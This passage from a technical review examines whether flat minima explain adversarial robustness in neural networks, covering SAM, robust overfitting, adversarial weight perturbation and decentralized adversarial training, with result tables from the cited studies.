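SAM doubled robust accuracy at 1/255 and slightly raised clean accuracy. At 2/255, its robust accuracy was only 6.5%, against about 50% for adversarial training. Wei and colleagues give no SAM result at 8/255, but an attacker with that radius can use every perturbation allowed at 2/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 6.5%, and probably close to zero.

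The gain can also be measured by how much larger a perturbation must be to reduce accuracy to the same level. Standard training leaves 13.6% accuracy at 1/255. If accuracy falls exponentially between the two tested radii, the network trained with ρ = 0.4 drops to that level at about 1.5/255. SAM thus increases the radius by a factor of about 1.5, and the same calculation for Euclidean attacks gives a similar factor. Going from 1/255 to the standard radius of 8/255 would take a factor of 8.

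Some of the same researchers ran a larger study, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). They trained 18-layer ResNets three times per setting and attacked them with several methods, including AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 32/255, a quarter of the standard 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
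|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. SAM's gain over SGD was smaller, at 14 points. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD alone added almost 18 points, so at this small perturbation radius the choice between Adam and SGD matters nearly as much as using SAM.

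The gain also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for the 18-layer ResNet, 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. The AutoAttack result for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the main table gives 47.8% and a later table gives 57.8%. The lower figure is more plausible, since a simpler ten-step attack at the same radius reduced accuracy to 53.5%.

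SAM's main advantage is that it does not reduce clean accuracy, though mild adversarial training reduces it only a little. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at a Euclidean radius of 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points compared with SGD and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.4% to 57.9%. SAM with ρ = 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under attack to 30.1%. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as standard training, so SAM gives a modest improvement in robustness with less computation.

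The improvement extends to text. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews, SAM lowered one word-swapping attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%.

### Why perturbing weights might help

Wei, Zhang and their colleagues explain the gain with the same correspondence between input changes and weight changes that the bounds rely on. Both kinds of change shift the features that a layer passes on. If the later layers learn to tolerate the shifts that SAM produces, they should also tolerate some of those that an attacker produces. In this view, SAM acts like a mild form of adversarial training that perturbs the features instead of the images.

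The argument makes a gain plausible, but two differences between weight changes and attacks suggest it would be small. First, SAM normally uses one weight change for a whole batch, whereas an attacker chooses a new perturbation for every image. Second, the ResNets in these experiments are convolutional, so each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A weight change therefore shifts the features by the same rule everywhere, while an attacker can alter each pixel separately.

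Both papers support the explanation with a toy model. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and no small perturbation can change its sign. The other n features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean μy, so each is weakly informative and easy to push the wrong way. A linear classifier adds up the features using weights w₁ for the robust feature and 1 for each of the others. Standard training gives

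w₁ = log(p/(1 − p))/(2μ).

Adversarial training with radius r < μ replaces μ with μ − r, which doubles the weight on the robust feature when μ = 0.1 and r = 0.05. In the papers' derivation, SAM with small ρ increases that weight by a factor of 1 + ⅔ρ², which is about 1.11 at ρ = 0.4.

Even this seems too generous. The 2023 paper fixes the other weights at 1, so SAM perturbs only w₁. The best value of w₁ is then the one for which the error is equally high at w₁ − ρ and w₁ + ρ. Expanding the error around its minimum gives a factor of 1 + ρ²/(3n), an increase of only 0.05% with 100 non-robust features and ρ = 0.4. The direction of the effect agrees with the theorem, but the model cannot account for the gains in the experiments. The effect also depends on the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by 10 changes no prediction but makes a perturbation of fixed size matter far less.

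### Sharper networks that do better

Networks trained with SAM may not even be flatter. Mason-Williams and colleagues included SAM in their function-centric study, which found that aids to generalization often lead to sharper minima. For each setting, they trained ten networks, using the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of examples throughout. The table shows averages for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

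| Training | Relative sharpness | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Augmented data | 2,903 | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Augmented data and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% | 71.4% |

SAM doubled relative sharpness and still improved both kinds of accuracy. Networks trained with augmented data were far sharper and even more accurate. The study's other two measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and the average change in loss under random weight changes, were also higher than the baseline for every method. The pattern held for other batch sizes and step sizes.

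There were exceptions. Weight decay alone made the networks sharper without improving accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it slightly reduced accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAM alone made the networks flatter and improved clean accuracy, as it was designed to do.

Lower confidence probably explains part of the rise in sharpness, because less confident predictions on the training images raise the term pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in relative sharpness. The reported test accuracies and generalization gaps imply that the baseline fitted 100% of the training images, the networks with augmented data 99.0%, and those with augmented data and SAM 97.7%. Flatness is still a poor guide here, since the more confident networks did worse on new images.

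The study did not test adversarial robustness. Its corrupted images contain ordinary disturbances such as noise, low contrast and compression, not changes chosen to fool a particular network. On RobustBench, the ordinary network keeps 73.46% accuracy under common corruptions but scores 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAM with ρ = 0.3 improved accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 34.9% to 32.6%.

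If SAM can double relative sharpness, we can't assume that flatter minima explain its gain in robustness in the attack experiments. To test whether they do, researchers would have to measure sharpness and robust accuracy on the same networks, with confidence held fixed.

### When training prefers fragile networks

Theorems about simple networks show that gradient training can reach a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies binary classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent without minibatch noise as the step size goes to zero.

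Earlier work had shown what happens once such a network classifies every training example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. Training therefore tends to find small weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin in the output. For a linear classifier, this also maximizes the distance from the examples to the decision boundary. With a hidden layer it can do the opposite.

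In one example, the training set has 1,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, with 500 in each class. Each input has length 100, and all are orthogonal to one another. One solution uses two hidden units, one per class. Each unit's weights are the sum of the inputs in its class, divided by 10,000, so every input produces the required output of +1 or −1. Another solution has a separate unit for every training input, with a negative bias that keeps the unit off for all the others.

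| Network | Change needed to flip a label | ½‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Two averaging units | About 3.2 | 0.45 |
| One unit per input | More than 25 | About 1,000 |

The averaging network is fragile because an attacker can move an input slightly along all 1,000 training directions at once, and the small effects add up. In the other network, only one unit responds near each training input. But the averaging network needs much smaller weights, so the training objective favours it.

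If we rescale the layers of each network to make it as flat as possible, the two have the same Hessian trace at these outputs, because every training input activates one unit that contributes an output of size 1. However, the largest stretch factor of the first-layer weights is about 11 times as high in the averaging network. Further training makes the averaging network flatter, since the curvature of the loss tends to zero as the weights grow, but the distance to the decision boundary stays at about 3.2.

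Vardi and colleagues prove that this fragility is general for nearly orthogonal d-dimensional inputs of length √d, with both classes making up a fixed share of the m examples. Whatever the network's width or initial weights, a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the label, flips the predicted label of every training example. A robust network would withstand changes of order √d. The theorem covers only the training examples, and it requires m to be at most about d/3 when the inputs are exactly orthogonal, and smaller when they are correlated. In experiments, the same perturbation still flipped almost all predicted labels when the dataset was much larger than the input dimension.

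In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions by assuming clustered data. Each of k clusters has a single label and a Gaussian spread around its centre, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. The training set can then be much larger than the input dimension. With high probability, the training bias leads to a network that classifies new inputs correctly, but also one for which a perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes the classification of nearly all of them. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of length √d/8.

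The theorems show that gradient training does not always find a robust network when one exists. However, they assume that the data form nearly orthogonal clusters, which photographs do not, and they do not cover deep networks or the noise in SGD.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weights an average of cluster centres. They found signs of the same averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argued that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust.

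Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the hidden units instead. They raised each unit's ReLU output to a power p and divided it by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. A unit then responds weakly unless its weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the input. If the weight vector is an average of 50 orthogonal centres, its cosine with each centre is only 0.14, and setting p = 3 multiplies the unit's response by 0.14², or about 0.02. This favours units whose weights each align with a single centre.

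For 100 clusters with centres of length 1, the averaging classifier fails at a perturbation of about 0.1. The classifier with one direction per cluster withstands almost 0.71, half the distance between two centres. Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that training reaches those classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. On real datasets, shallow networks with the new units were also much more robust than shallow ReLU networks.

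## Flatness of the loss on adversarial examples

Ordinary training leaves networks fragile at the usual attack radius, even when SAM makes them more tolerant of changes to their weights. Robustness is more closely linked to flatness after adversarial training, but the flatness is that of the adversarial loss Lₐ(θ). This loss is the average over the examples of the highest loss an attacker can cause within radius r, and Mądry and colleagues set it as the objective for robust training. It is flat at θ if it rises little when the weights change. Measuring this flatness requires a new attack at every setting of the weights, because the worst perturbation for one network may be harmless to another.

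A classifier gives each input the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For one example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). An attacker who can change each input value by 0.4 can lower the score by 0.4(|w₁| + |w₂|).

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Loss under the attack made for (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
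| (1, −0.5) | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.371 |

The ordinary loss is flat in w₂ because x₂ is zero, but the adversarial loss is not. In the last row, the old perturbation pushes x₂ in a direction that now helps the classifier, so reusing it makes the adversarial loss look much lower than it is. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, argue that two earlier studies found no link between flatness and robustness because they reused perturbations in this way.

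### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training approximately minimizes Lₐ. A common version starts from a random perturbation of each image in a batch and applies the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues ten times, with a step size of 2/255, clipping any change larger than 8/255. It then takes an SGD step on the perturbed images.

After a certain point, more adversarial training makes networks less robust to attacks on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this effect "robust overfitting" and found it on four image datasets.

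| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Best robust accuracy on test images | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the step size, and smoother schedules did not prevent the decline that followed. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. In a similar run by Wu, Xia and Wang, it reached 84% after 200 epochs, compared with 43% on test images, a robust generalization gap of 41 points. In ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy is below 10 points.

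Stopping training early prevents most of the damage from overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, matched TRADES, a newer method that also penalizes differences between the model's predictions on an image and on its perturbed copy. They used the test images to pick the stopping point, so the best scores are slightly too high.

Wu, Xia and Wang plotted the adversarial loss along random directions in weight space every 20 epochs. The loss was flat before the peak at epoch 103 and became sharper as the gap grew. But sharpness is only one of several proposed explanations for robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) cites one based on noisy labels and proposes another based on the features that classes share. It also finds that overfitting is much milder at a radius of 2/255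 than at 8/255.

### Nineteen ways to train

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) defines two numerical measures of flatness, because plots are hard to compare by eye. Both measure how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights change from θ to θ + v, with the adversarial examples recomputed for the changed network. In each layer, the norm of v is at most ξ times the norm of the weights.

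The average-case measure uses random changes with ξ = 0.5, and the worst-case measure searches for the most harmful change with ξ = 0.00075. A higher value of either measure means a sharper minimum. Because the changes are relative, rescaling the layers has almost no effect. Stutz and colleagues rescaled layers whose scale does not affect the output. Halving the weights raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505, while the worst-case measure stayed at about 6.5.

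They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with 19 variants of adversarial training. The table shows seven of these variants, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The flatness figures and the first two accuracy columns are for networks trained to the end.

| Variant | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Test images, early stopping |
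|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| SiLU units (a smooth version of ReLU) | 1.71 | 4.20 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Entropy-SGD (seeks wide valleys) | 0.28 | 1.80 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 2.68 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
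| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Across all the models in the study, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, while worst-case sharpness had a correlation of only 0.54. Worst-case sharpness is also noisy, since retraining the plain network changed it from about 6.5 to 5.1. Pretrained networks from RobustBench, which all used early stopping, were both flatter and more robust than the networks in the study.

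Part of the high correlation probably comes from confidence. When a network is confidently wrong about an image, multiplying its logits by a constant multiplies both the loss and the change in loss under a given relative change to the weights. Overconfident mistakes therefore raise both the loss and the measured sharpness, whether or not flatness affects which images an attacker can get misclassified. The plain network made many such mistakes. Its adversarial loss on test images reached about 4, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.3. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

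The early-stopping column suggests that flatness mainly tracks overfitting. All the variants trained without extra images scored between 42% and 47% when stopped early, although their final networks differed sixfold in average-case sharpness. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network and beat plain training by 4 points at the end of training, but was 2 points worse with early stopping. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since the test used 1,000 images. Networks with SiLU or one of two similar activation functions were flatter than the plain network by the worst-case measure and sharper by the average-case one, with no clear advantage in robustness. Smaller batches and Adam improved robustness without making plots of the adversarial loss look flatter.

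Every network in the study was adversarially trained, so the results concern how well robustness learned on the training images carries over to new ones. They do not show that flatness of the ordinary loss creates robustness. When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness on the ordinary loss of the same networks, its correlation with the adversarial loss fell from 0.85 to 0.27.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

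A correlation cannot show whether flatness prevents overfitting or whether less overfitting makes the loss flatter. Wu, Xia and Wang tested the first possibility by training for flatness directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), minimizes

max Lₐ(θ + v) over all v with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ for every layer l.

This is the SAM objective applied to the adversarial loss, with a separate radius for each layer. One update has four steps:

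1. Attack each image in the batch with ten gradient steps.
2. Keep those images fixed and move the weights uphill on their average loss, by at most γ = 0.005 of each layer's length.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights and take an SGD step.
4. Subtract the shift, so that only the SGD step remains.

The first step computes the attack against the unshifted network, so the attack is slightly out of date by the third step. Repeating the first two steps before each update gave little further improvement. AWP adds only about 8% to training time, because adversarial training already computes about eleven gradients per update and AWP adds one more.

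For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. Most of this gain came from avoiding overfitting, since the best robust accuracy at any point in training rose only from 52.8% to 55.4%. The next table gives the best scores of larger networks under AutoAttack.

| Method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
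| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP improves on early stopping, so it does more than prevent the late decline. But the same experiments show that a flatter adversarial loss is not always better. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. Random weight changes had to be as large as the weights themselves, 200 times the size of AWP's, to flatten the loss as much as AWP did, and at that size they made the network less robust. A small generalization gap is of little use unless the network also fits the perturbed training images well.

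Wu, Xia and Wang also justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on the error on new data of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound is the sum of the training error, the increase in that error caused by the noise, and a penalty that grows as the noise shrinks. For noise of the size AWP uses, the penalty is far too large for the bound to be informative. With ten million weights, 50,000 images and γ = 0.005, the penalty is about 8,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

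AWP is still in use. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain–computer interfaces whose users train a shared model without pooling their data, and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes it in work on fine-tuning models that connect images and text. However, the largest gains since 2020 have come from more data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model and reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. A network closer in size to those in the AWP table reached 63.35% with one million generated images. They report that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting.

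In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list AWP among the remedies for robust overfitting but call generated data arguably the most effective so far. The most robust network in the study by Stutz and colleagues was also trained with extra data. It was one of the flattest, although its training did not aim for flatness, so its flatness may be a result of reduced overfitting rather than the cause.

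### An escape argument for the adversarial loss

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) examines whether some ways of splitting adversarial training among K computers, or agents, escape sharp minima faster than others. In centralized training, the agents share one set of weights and average their gradients. If each agent uses a batch of B images, this is equivalent to ordinary SGD with batches of KB images. In decentralized training, each agent has its own data and weights and exchanges weights only with its neighbours. Under the "diffusion" rule, an agent takes an SGD step and then averages its weights with its neighbours'. Under the "consensus" rule, it averages first and then applies a gradient computed at its old weights.

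They define escaping efficiency after n steps as

ERₙ = the average over agents k of E[Lₐ(θₖ,ₙ)] − Lₐ(θ*),

where θₖ,ₙ are the weights of agent k and all agents start close to the minimum θ*. Their theorem gives

- centralized: ERₙ = (η/B)·e(n)
- decentralized: ERₙ = (η/B)·e(n) + η²·f(n)

The term e(n) comes from minibatch noise, and f(n) comes from differences between the agents' data. Consensus has the largest f(n), so it leaves sharp basins fastest, followed by diffusion and then centralized training. Cao and colleagues conclude that decentralized training escapes these basins faster than centralized training and favours flatter minima.

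The theorem requires large batches, with 1/B at most of order η, and an attack radius at most of order η². It does not specify the constants, so we cannot use it to determine which practical radii are small enough. It also assumes that every input has a single worst perturbation. This assumption fails at the weights (1, 0) in the first table, where changing x₂ does not affect the score and the adversarial loss has a kink, so its curvature is undefined.

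More basically, ERₙ measures how far the loss has risen, not whether the weights have left the basin. Suppose two agents have the losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², with no noise and no attack. Their average loss has a single minimum at θ = 0, so there is no other basin to escape to. Suppose also that each agent averages its own weight with its neighbour's, in proportions ¾ and ¼, and that η = 0.1. Under diffusion, the agents settle at ±0.09 and ERₙ stays at 0.004. Under consensus, they settle at ±0.17 and it stays at 0.014. In centralized training it is zero. The extra term reflects a permanent disagreement between the agents, which cancels when we average their weights.

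The theorem also covers only about 1/η steps, or roughly one unit of time in the diffusion model of SGD. Cao and colleagues say SGD can leave a basin in that time, but crossing the barrier in the earlier example of Kramers' formula took 138,000 units on average.

Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and judged flatness from plots of the adversarial loss along random directions. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training on CIFAR-10, with 16 agents and a batch size of 128 per agent.

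| Attack radius | Centralized | Diffusion | Consensus | Flatter networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 3/255 | 59.55% | 68.52% | 69.18% | Decentralized |
| Euclidean 128/255 | 52.26% | 60.02% | 60.76% | Decentralized |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.86% | 38.71% | 43.05% | No consistent order |

Under the two milder attacks, the decentralized networks were both flatter and more robust than the centralized ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the diffusion networks were noticeably sharper than the centralized ones but still more robust. Cao and colleagues attribute this to optimization. Centralized training used batches of 2,048 images and SGD without momentum, and at 8/255 it ended with a clearly higher error on the training images.
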